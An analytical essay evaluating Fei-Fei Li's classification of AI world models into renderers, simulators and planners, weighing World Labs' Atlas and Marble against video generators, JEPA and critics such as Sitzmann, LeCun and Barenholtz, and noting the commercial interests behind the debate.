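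The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that good agreement depends on which policies researchers test. A policy that gets into unfamiliar situations or exploits a flaw in the video may rank too high. So Li's claim is wrong about comparing similar policies on familiar tasks, but right about certifying that a robot is safe or works 99 per cent of the time.

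### Waymo's generated roads

Li cites Waymo as an example of successful simulation, and Waymo now also tests its cars in a simulator based on Genie 3, which Li classes as a renderer. Because Genie 3 learned from a very large collection of videos, Waymo can simulate situations that its own cars have never encountered. Engineers can control the simulation by changing how the car drives, rearranging the road and other traffic, or using words to request changes such as snow. They can also turn an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what a Waymo car would have sensed in the same scene.

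The driving control allows the kind of counterfactual that Li described. Engineers can take a recorded drive in which the car gave way and see whether it could safely have gone ahead. Waymo says that purely reconstructive methods such as Gaussian splats, which store a scene as many small coloured ellipsoids, break down when the new route strays too far from the recorded one, because nobody filmed what the car would see. The generative model invents the missing views. These are fine for testing how the car reacts to an elephant, but less useful for finding out what was really behind a parked lorry.

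The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google DeepMind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* notes that Waymo's announcement included no benchmark results or independent evaluations. The model is therefore good evidence that a serious company finds a system descended from a renderer useful, but it is weak evidence that the system's physics is accurate. Zhang and colleagues say that no existing benchmark gives policymakers an adequate basis for judging any world model in safety-critical use. Li would presumably approve of another system, OmniDreams, which avoids part of the problem by generating only what the car's sensors would pick up, while a conventional simulator handles traffic and physics.

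### Planning while the robot moves

World action models such as DreamZero do a simple kind of live planning by predicting a future and the actions that lead to it. A more deliberate planner predicts the results of several possible actions and chooses the best. *World Action Planner* (2026) compared such a planner with one that used the same AI agent, action proposals and robot controller but carried out its proposals without first predicting their results. The planner that predicted results did better, even though the other one's prompt warned about common mistakes.

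Speed is a problem because a robot that waits for a video can't react quickly (*ZimaBlue*, 2026). Before optimisation, DreamZero took 5.7 seconds to produce 1.6 seconds of movement. Ye and colleagues cut this to 0.15 seconds with faster software, newer chips and a version that needs only one denoising step. Simple-WAM took 0.075 seconds on a single gaming graphics card, about a quarter of the time its rival needed to generate full frames.

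Li's sentence is about training, so it doesn't strictly cover live planning, but both uses depend on whether the video model can be trusted. The model can be less reliable for live planning than for other uses of its predictions, because the next camera image soon shows whether a prediction was right. If a cup vanishes from a predicted video, the next image will show it still on the table. But that correction comes too late if the robot has already knocked the cup onto the floor.

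## Whether explicit geometry is the remedy

A cup can vanish from a generated video because nothing in the video records that the cup exists. Li's remedy is to build models that keep such a record and can output it. In the June essay she called simulation the bridge between rendering and planning. Three months later World Labs released Atlas, a model that can output geometry as well as pictures.

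### Simulation as the link

In World Labs' June essay, Li wrote that language is an abstraction of the world and pixels are a projection of it, while geometry, physics and dynamics "are the world itself". She concluded that a model that masters simulation can derive the other two outputs. It can make a picture by computing what a camera would see from a given place, and help with planning by predicting what each possible action would do, so that a program can choose the best one.

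Recovering geometry from a picture is harder than drawing a picture from geometry, because a small ball nearby and a large one further away can look the same in a single image. Li's asymmetry is therefore real, at least for single images. It is weaker for video, because moving the camera and pushing objects reveal much of what can't be seen in one image. A simulator can also lack information, since even with the shape and mass of everything in a room, it could not draw the room without the colours and the positions of the lamps.

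Whether simulation has to be the link depends on what "simulation" means. NVIDIA turned a video generator into the robot controller DreamZero without building an explicit model of the scene. But DreamZero does predict what will happen next, and one could call that simulation. World Labs uses the word in both ways. Li's essay defines a simulator as a model that outputs state. On Hacker News in September, in a thread started by johnsutor (2026), a World Labs co-founder posting as jcjohns defined simulators as models that "predict how the world responds to actions". Genie 3 arguably meets the second definition but not the first. Li's argument is persuasive if simulation means predicting consequences, but much less so if it means explicit geometry.

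### What Marble outputs

World Labs' earlier product, Marble, turns text, images, video or a rough spatial layout into a 3D scene. It outputs the scene as Gaussian splats for viewing and a collision mesh for computation.

In the standard format, each splat has a position, a width along each of three axes, an orientation, an opacity and a colour that can change with the viewing angle. To draw a view, a program projects the splats onto the screen and blends them from front to back. If the front splat at some pixel is red with an opacity of 0.6 and the one behind it is blue and opaque, the pixel comes out 60 per cent red and 40 per cent blue. Drawing is fast. A cup in the scene stays where it was however often the camera turns away, because the file hasn't changed.

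Those numbers don't include mass or a coefficient of friction. The format also doesn't specify which splats belong to the cup and which to the table, or exactly where the cup's surface is, since splats are fuzzy at the edges. A simulated gripper that closed on a cup made only of splats would pass through it.

The collision mesh fixes part of this by giving the gripper something to touch. DeepLearning.AI's *Generated, Editable Virtual Spaces* describes Marble's version as simplified geometry that defines object boundaries for physics simulation. But the objects' mass and friction still have to come from elsewhere, such as an engineer or a default setting in the physics engine.

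Suppose an engine gives every object the density of water, and its simplified mesh fills in a cup's hollow, so that the cup has a volume of 300 cm³ and a mass of 0.3 kg. With a friction coefficient of 0.5, the simulated cup can resist a push of up to 0.5 × 0.3 × 9.81, or about 1.47 N. It would not move under a push of 1 N, but the real cup, which has a mass of 0.1 kg, would slide. The prediction would be wrong even if the mesh matched the outside of the cup to the millimetre.

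Marble outputs explicit geometry but relies on the user's choice of engine for physics. That helps explain why Li's essay and the Stanford policy brief classify Marble differently.

### The difficulties Li grants

The first problem Li acknowledges is a shortage of data. Renderers can learn from internet video, she writes, but 3D data that also records shapes, materials and physical behaviour is rarer by orders of magnitude. People who film everyday objects rarely record physical properties such as weight. This may be the most serious objection to her approach.

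She also warns that AI-generated geometry can look correct but have intersecting surfaces or the wrong scale, and that either fault can produce "nonsensical physics". Some physics engines treat contact as a very stiff spring. If the spring's stiffness is 10,000 newtons per metre and a 0.1 kg cup starts 1 cm inside a table, the engine pushes it out with 100 N, about a hundred times its weight, and the cup shoots into the air.

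A wrong scale is less dramatic and harder to notice, because every proportion on the screen is correct. In a room generated at half its proper size, a cup falls from a 37.5 cm table in 0.28 seconds instead of from a 75 cm table in 0.39 seconds. The cup also has an eighth of the proper volume, and an eighth of the mass if the material is the same. Li's complaint that renderers produce results that look right but are wrong applies to generated geometry too.

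Explicit geometry is easier to check than video. A program can search it for intersecting surfaces, and anyone can measure whether a door is about 2 m high. Somebody would have to reconstruct the geometry from a video before running the same checks.

The other two difficulties are older than generative AI. Simulations still differ from reality, and a scene that combines rigid objects, soft objects, fluids and cloth takes orders of magnitude more computation to simulate than a scene with only one of them. Spilling a cup of coffee on a tablecloth involves three of the four. A video generator, by contrast, needs the same amount of computation for a waterfall as for a brick, which makes video models attractive even though the waterfall's physics may be wrong.

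### How Atlas works

World Labs introduced Atlas on 1 September. Its *Atlas* (2026) describes the model as a multimodal autoregressive diffusion transformer. Like Wan2.1, it is a diffusion transformer, but it generates one item at a time, each based on the items before it, much as a chatbot produces words. The items can be text, images or depth maps, which store a distance for every pixel. Every image and depth map comes with a camera pose. World Labs' longer technical report of 8 December, *Atlas* (2026), reports that the final model has 14 billion parameters and trains on sequences of 128 views.

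Making a scene goes roughly like this:

1. The user supplies one or more pictures with their camera poses. Software can work out the poses if the pictures overlap. The user can also place unrelated pictures in space by hand, and Atlas then invents the doorways and corridors between them.
2. The user chooses a camera pose for the next view.
3. Atlas starts from noise and turns it into that one view, using all the earlier views and their poses.
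4. The new view joins the sequence, so that later views can match it. Later views never change it, which means the program can compute its contribution once and reuse it.
5. If the user wants geometry, Atlas predicts a depth map, in a single step.
6. Each depth value fixes a point in space. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a pixel 200 to the right of centre with a depth of 5 m belongs to a point 5 m ahead and 200 × 5/1,000 = 1 m to the right. The camera pose then gives the point's place in the room.
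7. Together, the points from all the views make a point cloud. Atlas fills the remaining gaps and converts the result into Gaussian splats.

The camera poses are the only explicit geometry in the first four steps. The December report says that training on images and video gives Atlas an "implicit understanding of 3D". Further training on smaller sets of depth data produces Atlas-3D, a version that also outputs depth maps and splats. *VG3R* similarly turned Wan2.1 into a program for reconstructing scenes.

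This is also a sensible answer to the shortage of 3D data, because the model learns about space mostly from plentiful pictures and needs the scarce 3D data mainly to learn how to output depth. World Labs found that pretraining on images and pretraining on video each improved the explicit 3D predictions.

### What World Labs tested

The September announcement reports two tests. In the first, Atlas and five video generators each received one picture and a camera path of one to three movements. Outside raters chose the video that followed the path better. They preferred Atlas to MiniMax H3 in 75 per cent of comparisons, to Gemini Omni Flash in 81, to Happy Horse 1.1 in 86, to FLUX 3 in 93 and to Seedance 2.5 in 94. Its lead grew as the paths became more complicated.

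The comparison is uneven because Atlas received the exact path as numbers, while the other models received a description in words. World Labs acknowledges that better prompts might have helped some of them. The result is useful to a director who wants a particular shot, but it is weak evidence about which model has the better geometry and no evidence about physics. Seedance 2.5 did worst in this comparison, although it had the best scores in two of the physics tests described earlier.

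The second test was 3D reconstruction, in which each model received several pictures of a real or computer-made scene with their camera poses and predicted a 3D point for every pixel. The error is the distance between the predicted and true points, divided by how far away the true point is. Atlas averaged 25.3 thousandths over seven datasets, and the next best model averaged 28.7. The table gives errors in thousandths, and the best rival is not always the same model.

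| Dataset | Mostly shows | Atlas | Best rival |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DTU | Small objects in a laboratory | 8.6 | 9.7 |
| ETH3D | Buildings, rooms and outdoor areas | 9.3 | 11.4 |
| NRGBD | Computer-made rooms | 6.5 | 10.5 |
| ScanNet | Real rooms | 12.4 | 15.7 |
| 7-Scenes | Small real rooms | 37.8 | 39.3 |
| Tanks and Temples | Large objects and buildings | 42.4 | 40.2 |
| KITTI | Streets, filmed from a car | 60.0 | 60.2 |

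This is a strong result for a model that also generates pictures, since all five rivals were built for reconstruction, but it is less impressive in absolute terms. For a wall 4 m away, an error of 25.3 thousandths is about 10 cm, and the next best model's error would be about 11.5 cm. On the streets, where Atlas and its best rival are practically tied, a building 20 m away would be off by 1.2 m. Errors at neighbouring points may partly cancel when someone measures the width of a stairwell, but the results are still not accurate enough for an engineer to approve a plan based on them.

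The test also gave the models the camera poses. The distances between cameras set the overall scale, which can't be determined from the pictures alone. Somebody with a handful of phone photos would have to estimate both the poses and the scale. The test was also limited to surfaces that appear in the pictures. When Atlas generates the back of a robot from a photo of its front, there is no true answer to compare it with, though one could still check whether the generated surfaces cut through each other.

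Most importantly, neither test measures physics, since nobody pushed, dropped or tilted anything. Atlas could reconstruct the two identical-looking cups perfectly, except for the steel disc and its effects, and the reconstruction wouldn't show which one slides.

World Labs presents Atlas as a tool for robotics. The company reconstructed two large spaces, each from 24 frames of phone video, and Atlas then generated the colour and depth images that a robot's cameras would record as it moved through them. Those images provide much of what a robot needs to practise navigation, as long as it doesn't collide with anything. The company makes a weaker claim about handling objects, saying that Atlas "aids in building" a simulation that captures how things move. World Labs doesn't explain in the announcement which part of that simulation computes the contacts.

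Moving scenes seem to be a weakness. On Hacker News, the user modeless noticed that time appeared to stand still in the demonstrations whenever the camera moved. The co-founder jcjohns pointed to a clip with moving cars but agreed this was an area to improve.

### The November releases

World Labs' *Frameboy* (2026) describes a real-time version of Atlas, released as a demo on 5 November, that streams up to 15 frames a second from cloud computers while the user steers the camera. The demo succeeds RTFM, which mostly filled in views between existing ones, whereas Atlas can build a scene from a single image or a caption. World Labs admits that Frameboy is "not cheap" compared with drawing a scene on the user's own device. The company hopes that models like Atlas will serve as "generative renderers", which puts Frameboy in the category that Li criticised in June.

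A week later, on 12 November, the company opened Atlas to the public. The Chinese outlet ifanr (爱范儿), in *李飞飞最新世界模型正式开放* (2026), tried the four web tools that came with it. Among them, Viewfinder builds a scene from up to 64 pictures, Relight changes the lighting, and Splat to Mesh converts splats into a textured mesh for a game engine. In September a Hacker News user, Stevvo, had called Atlas useless for planning game levels because it produced splats with nothing to collide with. Splat to Mesh partly addresses that complaint.

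The fourth tool, Chisel, works in the opposite order. The reporter uploaded a childlike drawing of houses, a tree and a winding path. An AI agent, which appears from the price list to run on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, built a plain 3D model of the scene, added doors and windows, and repaired parts that floated in the air or stuck through each other. Only then did Atlas turn the model into finished pictures. Atlas does paint a skin in Chisel, but over a 3D model that anyone can measure. The repairs also show why explicit geometry is useful in practice, since the agent could find the faults before anyone had to look at a picture.

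World Labs' prices give a rough idea of how it expects people to use its tools. A Viewfinder frame costs 50 credits, while a complete explicit splat scene costs 5,000, a hundred times as much.

### An answer that still generates pixels

Atlas is closer to a video model than readers of the June essay might have expected. On Hacker News, World Labs co-founder jcjohns placed it "somewhere between renderer and simulator" and corrected a user who thought the company was betting everything on explicit 3D. Many of the September results, jcjohns said, were generated frames with no explicit 3D scene underneath. When another user asked whether an invented chair would still be there after the camera turned away, jcjohns said it would, and that Atlas could do this without a point cloud or splats.

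The December report goes further, arguing that "views are all you need for world modeling" because pictures from different places and times can represent a world flexibly, and software can recover explicit geometry from them when needed. The report lists Li under "scientific leadership". In June she had called pixels a mere projection of the world.

The two positions can be reconciled. In June Li was writing about what a model should be able to output, and she predicted that a single model would eventually switch between pictures, physical structure and actions. The December report is about how to train such a model and what to store inside it. World Labs had taken a similar position with RTFM in October 2025, when it said the model could scale partly because it did without explicit 3D representations.

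But Atlas undermines one part of the June argument. Li implied that the buildings under the drone fall apart because the model has no explicit understanding of three-dimensional structure. If Atlas can keep buildings intact without an explicit scene, the lack of one can't be why they fall apart in other models. Camera poses are a more likely explanation. jcjohns said that one of the biggest differences between the two models is that Genie 3 receives keyboard commands and has to learn how these change the view, while Atlas receives the camera's exact position. This explanation is more modest than the June essay's, and more plausible. It also fits the WorldExam results, where models with an exact camera path did far better on round trips.

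Explicit geometry clearly provides something to measure, edit and collide with, but it doesn't provide the physics. Architects, game developers and anyone who wants to use a physics engine need that geometry.

### Sitzmann's case against choosing the format

Vincent Sitzmann, who leads the Scene Representation Group at MIT, thinks researchers should stop requiring models to represent the world in 3D. Sitzmann's *The Bitter Lesson of Computer Vision* takes its title from computer scientist Richard Sutton's argument that general methods which benefit from more computing power eventually beat methods with human knowledge built in. Computer vision has traditionally turned images into intermediate forms, such as labels, outlines or 3D reconstructions, for other programs to use. Sitzmann expects these tasks to stop being separate steps, as happened with edge detection, which researchers once considered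 a necessary first step and which large networks now learn without being explicitly trained to do it. He expects a single system to learn to turn visual input directly into actions.

He also dislikes conventional simulators, telling Woods (2026) in *The Revolutionary Implications of World Models* that writing one is so complicated that "realistically, it just doesn't work". He sees video generators as a first glimpse of a universal simulator, which learns physics from footage. His example is Oasis, a playable imitation of Minecraft in which a video model generates every frame and nobody wrote code for the world.

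There are good arguments for this. Footage is plentiful, so the shortage of 3D data matters less. Any format that people choose also suits some things better than others. A mesh, for example, describes a table well but smoke poorly.

Sitzmann's remark about simulators is too strong, though, given what World Labs' robots and walking robots have learned in them. The universal simulator still seems some way off, since the generators do poorly on free fall.

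He acknowledges other limits. "Pixels don't control a robot", he told Woods, so somebody has to turn a generated video into movements. For example, his group's Large Video Planner generates a video of a person picking up a mug, and software then tracks the hand and copies its path onto a robot. He also describes a "goldfish problem", in which a player in the generated Minecraft turns away from a mountain and turns back to find it changed or gone. Scientific American's *The next AI revolution could start with world models* gives a similar example, in which a dog loses its collar when it runs behind a love seat, and the love seat then becomes a sofa.

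To fix this, Sitzmann wants models that keep a consistent internal map of places outside the camera's view. That seems very similar to what Li wants. They differ over whether developers should specify the map's form or the model should learn it during training.

*The flavor of the bittersweet lesson for computer vision* (2026), a reply from Brown University, disputes another premise, that action is the sole purpose of computer vision. This matters for Li's two examples, the robot and the architect. A robot uses a 3D reconstruction only as a means to an end, so it loses nothing if it does well without one. But an architect surveying a building wants the measurements themselves, and will still ask for explicit geometry however good the models get.

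Li does not seem to have answered Sitzmann directly, but Atlas is a kind of answer, and with it World Labs concedes a lot. According to the December report, Atlas learns from images and video with "minimal inductive bias", meaning few built-in assumptions. World Labs even trains it with a modified version of diffusion forcing, a method from Sitzmann's group. In diffusion forcing, each frame in a training sequence has its own amount of noise, and the model learns to generate a frame from noisy earlier ones. The earlier frames are clean when the model is in use, so World Labs trains Atlas with clean copies of them.

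The camera pose is the main piece of hand-chosen geometry left. Sitzmann would presumably expect a larger model to infer the camera's movement on its own, and models trained only on video already contain rough estimates of it. Developers can test whether supplying the pose still helps at ten or a hundred times the scale.

### LeCun's case against generating pixels

Yann LeCun's objection applies to Atlas as much as to any text-to-video model. He has argued for years that a model of the world should not predict pixels, because most of what is in a picture is unpredictable and irrelevant. When a car drives past a tree on a windy day, the leaves may fill a quarter of the frame, and no model can predict where each one will be in a second. A video generator still has to draw every leaf somewhere. The car, whose position matters, may take up far fewer pixels.

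LeCun's alternative is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An encoder E turns the present frames x into a list of numbers. A predictor P takes this list, and an action a if there is one, and predicts the list that the encoder will produce from the later frames y. Training tries to make the difference small:

L = ‖P(E(x), a) − E(y)‖

Since the model never has to redraw the leaves, the encoder can leave them out. But the encoder could also bring the loss to zero by giving the same list for every video. That would make the model useless, so developers need extra measures to prevent it.

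A robot can plan with such a model. It encodes a picture of the goal as a list of numbers, predicts the list that each of several possible actions would produce, and carries out the action whose list is closest to the goal's. Real lists are far longer, but if the goal were (3, 1) and two actions led to (2, 1) and (3, 0.8), the distances would be 1 and 0.2, so the robot would choose the second. Meta tried this in 2025 with V-JEPA 2 and less than 62 hours of robot recordings. Working from pictures of the goal, robot arms picked up and put down objects in two laboratories that were new to the model.

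Some of the evidence from video models supports LeCun. Simple-WAM controlled robots well without fully generating its images. But its network had learned by generating video, which suggests that predicting pixels is a good way to learn even if the pixels are later discarded. The results on geometry are mixed, since V-JEPA ranked between the generators CogVideoX and Wan2.1 in Huang and colleagues' probing tests.

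An encoder that is free to leave out details may also leave out ones that matter later, because nothing specifies in advance which those will be. It can omit a hairline crack in a cup as easily as a leaf.

Li would probably reply that people need to be able to observe the state, as she demanded in November 2025. An architect can't use a list of abstract numbers, and an engineer can't tell from it why a robot crushed a cup. LeCun could fairly respond that people reach for a cup without consulting a mesh. To some extent the two are building for different customers. SiliconANGLE describes LeCun's company, AMI Labs, as focused on physical planning, while Li's company, World Labs, sells scenes that people look at, edit and export. They compete in robotics, where a shared test would be more informative than either argument. Two robots would have the same arm, the same objects and the same hours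 of recordings, but one would plan in a reconstructed scene and the other in LeCun's abstract space.

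## How developers and commentators have responded

Sitzmann and LeCun were arguing about pixels and geometry long before Li published her taxonomy. The cognitive scientist Elan Barenholtz responded directly to her essay in a Substack note on 5 June, two days after it appeared. He praised the taxonomy as useful, then asked whether AI needs a model of the world at all.

### The objection that no model is needed

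Barenholtz thinks generative models contain nothing like a simulator or an inner scene. They learn how sequences continue, and he thinks that is enough. A language model picks up grammar this way and a music model picks up melody, so a video model can pick up physics. His argument runs roughly like this:

1. Video generators produce scenes in which objects fall, collide and pass behind one another, and bodies move with "subtle, accurate mechanics".
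2. No physics engine runs underneath, with a constant for gravity or a list of objects.
3. So the physics in the clips comes from patterns in the training footage, which real physics shaped.
4. If the next step in the sequence is an action, and its result becomes the next input, then continuing the sequence starts to look like an agent moving through a world.
5. So AI may not need world models, and perhaps people don't either.

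Li would accept Barenholtz's premise that renderers have no underlying objects "in any explicit sense", since she writes that they have no "explicit understanding" of three-dimensional structure. She concludes that nobody should rely on their output, while he thinks the explicit structure is unnecessary.

Barenholtz goes further than step 2 when he denies that generators contain anything like an inner scene. But Huang and colleagues recovered depth, camera pose and 3D positions from Wan2.1's activations. He could reply that a generator need not use everything a probe can recover. Ding's experiment supports that reply, since editing the camera direction inside an image generator did not turn the view in the picture.

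If a ball rolls at 0.5 m/s behind a box 1 m wide, it is hidden for about two seconds, or 48 frames at 24 frames a second. A generator needs the ball's speed to make it reappear at the right moment, and none of those 48 frames shows that speed. Barenholtz can fairly reply that the generator can use earlier frames and needs no list of objects. But a network that works out a hidden ball's speed and uses it to time the ball's return is doing part of a simulator's job, so the remaining disagreement is mostly about what the word "model" means.

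Step 1 is the weakest. Gao and colleagues found that generators mostly get free fall wrong, though it is very basic mechanics. Seedance 2.5 also failed when the melting ice held a stone, as one would expect from a system that had learned only how melting ice usually looks. So Barenholtz may well be right about how today's generators work. But if he is, that counts against his conclusion, because a robot also has to cope with unusual cases, such as a stone in the ice.

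Step 4 has held up better. DreamZero works in a loop close to the one he describes, and it beat two rivals that had not started from a video model. Whether it succeeds without a world model again depends partly on how the term is defined, because DreamZero predicts what will happen when the robot acts, and Li said in August that world models do this.

The objection does not help with Li's other example, the building, because an architect still needs something to measure.

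### What developers say about their own models

Li's examples of renderers are World Labs' own RTFM and two Google models, Genie 3 and the image generator Nano Banana. She does not name OpenAI, Runway, Kuaishou or ByteDance. The developers' statements below are about their own models and are not replies to her.

Shlomi Fruchter and Jack Parker-Holder, who co-lead work on Genie, explained it in Google's *Ask a Techspert*, an undated interview that followed the launch of Project Genie, a public prototype. Fruchter said that a world model predicts what will happen next from an agent's actions, and that it "learns a representation of the world" by doing so. Barenholtz denies roughly this, although engineers often use "representation" to mean any useful list of numbers inside a network.

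Fruchter also said that Genie simulates effects such as rain and spilled water "with no game engine running in the background". A user who bumps into a ball on the floor will see it roll, as a real ball would. When the model works well, he added, "it looks realistic". Li says looking realistic is the goal of renderers, but it is a weak standard for physics, since a ball can roll convincingly at the wrong speed.

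The first use Parker-Holder suggested for world models was training AI agents where real-world practice would be dangerous or costly. Li says renderers cannot be trusted for this when the agent is a robot. Parker-Holder also suggested walking a school class through ancient Rome and showing people what it is like to be a firefighter. The class mostly needs Rome to look convincing, provided the history is right. But a generated fire could mislead someone about how quickly smoke fills a room, leaving them worse off than if they had learned nothing. Parker-Holder claimed only that people would get an idea of the job.

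In a 2025 workshop abstract, Philip Ball and Stephen Spencer called Genie 3 "a significant advance from static video generation" to interactive simulation. They distinguish clips people can only watch from worlds they can act in. Li classifies models by output, so she groups Genie 3 with ordinary text-to-video models. Ball and Spencer's distinction seems more useful for training robots, because a robot has to see the results of its own actions. Li's is more useful for buildings, where somebody has to take measurements.

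OpenAI used the word "simulator" more loosely when it introduced Sora in 2024, calling the model a world simulator. DeepTech, writing about Li's essay, gave this as an example of the confusion over terms. Sora output no state and took no actions, so it was not a simulator in Li's sense or in Ball and Spencer's. Its physics also did not stand out in Zheng and colleagues' comparison.

NVIDIA has built products that suit both sides of the debate. It turned a video generator into DreamZero, and it also offers Cosmos Transfer. According to TMTPost (钛媒体), in *李飞飞不等了* ("Fei-Fei Li stops waiting", October 2026), Cosmos Transfer uses a conventional simulator for geometry and physics, and a generative model only to make the pictures realistic and varied. Li would have little reason to object to this approach.

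TMTPost also reports that the team behind Matrix-Game, an interactive video model from the Chinese company Kunlun, divides a world model's work into understanding the present state, predicting the next one and drawing it. TMTPost adds that most models skip to the drawing. That can't be quite right, because a generator that shows a cup sliding off a table and then falling has predicted something, even if it gets the speed wrong.

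Zhu Jun of Tsinghua University, who co-founded the company behind the video generator Vidu, has his own classification. In September, 机器之心 (Jiqizhixin) covered it under a headline that also named Li. Zhu's team lists understanding, imagination and action as the core abilities of a general world model and ranks systems on five levels, of which existing ones have reached the first three. Li doesn't rank her categories, so a renderer could be excellent without becoming a planner, whereas Zhu's levels lead towards one general system. Li also expects a single model eventually, so the two differ mainly on how to describe today's products.

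Zhu's team trained its robot model Motus2 on about 130,000 hours of first-person recordings of people, compared with a little over 100 hours of robot recordings. This imbalance fits Li's complaint that robot data is scarce, but it also shows how much the team hopes to get from ordinary footage without explicit geometry.

### Readers and reporters

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) reprinted the opening of Li's essay, up to the loop of states, observations and actions. One of the two reader comments under the excerpt welcomed the loop, saying that "world model" had become a Rorschach test in which each group of researchers saw its own work. The reader thought a shared diagram turns a quarrel over a buzzword into a taxonomy. But agreeing on the diagram does not settle how to classify a model. The Shanghai team began with the same loop and still thought Li had left out something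 fundamental: how a model represents the world internally.

The other reader argued that people need more than prediction, because they also learn which information to trust, when to change their minds and which actions are acceptable. Li's definition of a planner doesn't cover forbidden actions. This matters because a planner could perfectly predict contact like that in Google DeepMind's tests, where a robot touched a person's hand, without treating it as a reason to stop. Li could answer that "without touching anyone" belongs in the goal. The reader also claimed that mechanisms like human judgement are the only starting point they have seen work, but cited only their own research and did not describe it.

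The Associated Press covered the essay in a report on world models that Fortune carried on 24 June. The report softened Li's claim slightly, saying that renderers can't be trusted to teach robots "much". It also quoted Louis Castricato, whose start-up Overworld builds game worlds that change as a character moves through them. "We optimize for interaction above anything else," he said. His product is hard to classify in Li's terms, because it puts interaction ahead of the visual fidelity that she says matters most in a renderer, and a game world doesn't need the faithful physics of a simulator.

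Steve Jang, an investor in Overworld, told the AP that he expects many types of models rather than "one large, dense model to rule them all". Li, by contrast, predicts a unified model. Jang gave no technical reason for his view. His firm has also invested in a weather-modelling company and a maker of specialised chips, so a future with many kinds of model would suit it. Neither prediction is easy to test yet. Atlas already combines pictures with depth maps, but it does not choose actions for a robot.

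### A ledger for generated worlds

Some Chinese writers took Li's categories further. In August 2026, Liu Zidong (刘紫东) argued in *李飞飞押注的空间智能*, an article on the technology site Leiphone, that most generated worlds look good but are of little use because they lack a ledger (底账). By this Liu means a record of what is in the world and what each action has changed, so that a program can inspect the changes and reverse them if necessary.

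The ledger would hold three sorts of information about a door, for example:

- what it is and what it is for
- its size, position and boundaries
- whether it is open at the moment

Liu also distinguishes editing a world, which changes its rules, from acting within those rules. A program should handle deleting a wall differently from pushing a door open. If a user moves a table, it should remain the same table, and the program should recompute only what the move affects. Liu wants a history of changes as well, because a snapshot of the room doesn't show how it came to be that way.

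This account describes what a renderer lacks more precisely than Li's phrase about explicit structure. It also explains why a mesh is not enough, since a mesh of a door does not record that somebody has just locked it. Liu cites an experiment in which a language model failed in all 50 attempts to write out a complete graph of events. The results became stable once a separate program tracked the objects, timing and permitted operations.

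But that experiment tested a language model, so it doesn't show that a video model needs the same help. A ledger can also contain errors, such as the wrong mass for a real cup, though keeping one makes them easier to find and undo.

Liu then recommends the design of a Chinese start-up, Shengjing Technology (生境科技), as the solution. The company reportedly updates part of a scene in about 20 seconds. Liu compares this with slower systems, including World Labs' own, which take about five minutes to generate a complete world and nearly an hour to produce a high-quality mesh. The comparison is unfair because updating part of a scene is a smaller job than generating all of it. World Labs' quick drafts also take about 20 seconds.

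### TMTPost changes its mind about Marble

The account that called text-to-video "painted skin" in June published another article on the subject in October, after AMD had agreed to buy World Labs. TMTPost again labelled the article as AI-generated. This time the account classed Li's own product, Marble, as a renderer, which would make it a painted skin too by the June headline's logic. The article described Marble as a good tool for game, film and virtual-reality teams.

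TMTPost's classification of Marble as a renderer is too harsh, since Marble outputs collision meshes as well as splats, though Stanford's policy brief classified it the same way. TMTPost also complains that the market often prices renderers as if they were planners. Marble could easily be mispriced this way, because a buyer who hears "world model" may expect it to predict what happens when a robot pushes an object.

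TMTPost was also more favourable to synthetic data than in June. Some people object that a model that barely understands physics will teach robots the wrong things. According to TMTPost, people in the industry reply that generated data is valuable because it is cheap, varied and easy to control. Pilots similarly practise engine failures in simulators that don't feel exactly like a real aircraft, because practising them in the air is too dangerous. As evidence, the article cites the Ctrl-World study, in which further training on generated data alone raised a robot's success rate with unfamiliar objects and instructions from 38.7 to 83.4 per cent.

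The result is a strong counterexample to Li's sentence about training robots, although the robot's policy had already learned its basic skills elsewhere before this further training. The comparison with pilots is weaker than it looks, because cheap, varied data is valuable only if it is accurate about whatever the robot is supposed to learn. A flight simulator can get the feel of the controls slightly wrong and still be useful, but if the simulated plane kept climbing with no engines, the training would be harmful.

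The article also quotes a warning from the computer scientist Zhou Zhihua that errors in a world model's multi-step predictions grow with the square of the number of steps. For example, if a model gets a ball's acceleration wrong by a constant 0.1 m/s², the predicted position is off by ½ × 0.1 × t² metres after t seconds, which is 5 cm after one second and 5 m after ten. The warning applies to any model that predicts far ahead, and a simulator with explicit state and a wrong friction coefficient would drift in the same way.

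### The commercial interests

In World Labs' June essay, Li called the simulator "the most consequential of the three" and presented Marble as the company's first move into simulation, so she stood to gain if readers agreed with her.

Two firms that reprinted Li's critique, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) and Radical Ventures, led World Labs' initial funding of $230 million with New Enterprise Associates, according to Fortune's *Fei-Fei Li*. Radical's excerpt left out the drone shot but kept the sentence about buildings and robots, and it ended with Li's description of Marble. Radical told its readers that World Labs was one of its portfolio companies and that Li was Radical's "Scientific Partner". The a16z introduction did not mention the firm's stake, though a general notice at the foot of the page linked to a list of its investments. Martin Casado, who interviewed Li in July about the robotics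 acquisition, also works for a16z.

World Labs' investors also include Nvidia and Autodesk, which makes design software for architects. So when Li quoted Nvidia's estimate of a trillion-dollar market for Omniverse, she was quoting one of her own backers. However, Nvidia also develops the video-based Cosmos models, so its interests were mixed.

AMD announced on 28 September that it would buy World Labs for $8.2 billion in stock. It completed the purchase in November, according to Evertiq's *AMD completes acquisition of World Labs* (2026), and Li became AMD's chief scientist and an executive vice president. EconoTimes' *AMD Completes World Labs Acquisition, Expanding Its AI Research Team* (2026) dates the announcement of the completion to 16 November. AMD had already invested in World Labs in an earlier funding round, according to AMD's *Investing in World Labs*. The two companies had also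 been working since 2025 on running World Labs' models efficiently on AMD's chips, Li said in her announcement, quoted in Oreskovic's *AMD acquires startup cofounded by ‘godmother of AI’ Fei-Fei Li* (2026).

By TMTPost's figures, investors had valued World Labs at about $5.4 billion in February, and AMD paid roughly 50% more seven months later. World Labs had never published its revenue. AMD wanted researchers who could help it design chips for future models, and TMTPost suggests it also wanted to keep the team away from Nvidia. Neither reason depends on whether a renderer can train a robot, so the price shouldn't be treated as evidence for Li's argument. TMTPost concluded that the sale shows the value of World Labs' team and name but doesn't settle whether the 3D approach will win.

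The sale also changes Li's interests somewhat. AMD's processors can run video generators as well as simulators, so her new employer can profit from either. But she wrote the essay in June as the head of an independent company with a product to sell, so it makes sense to judge it on that basis.

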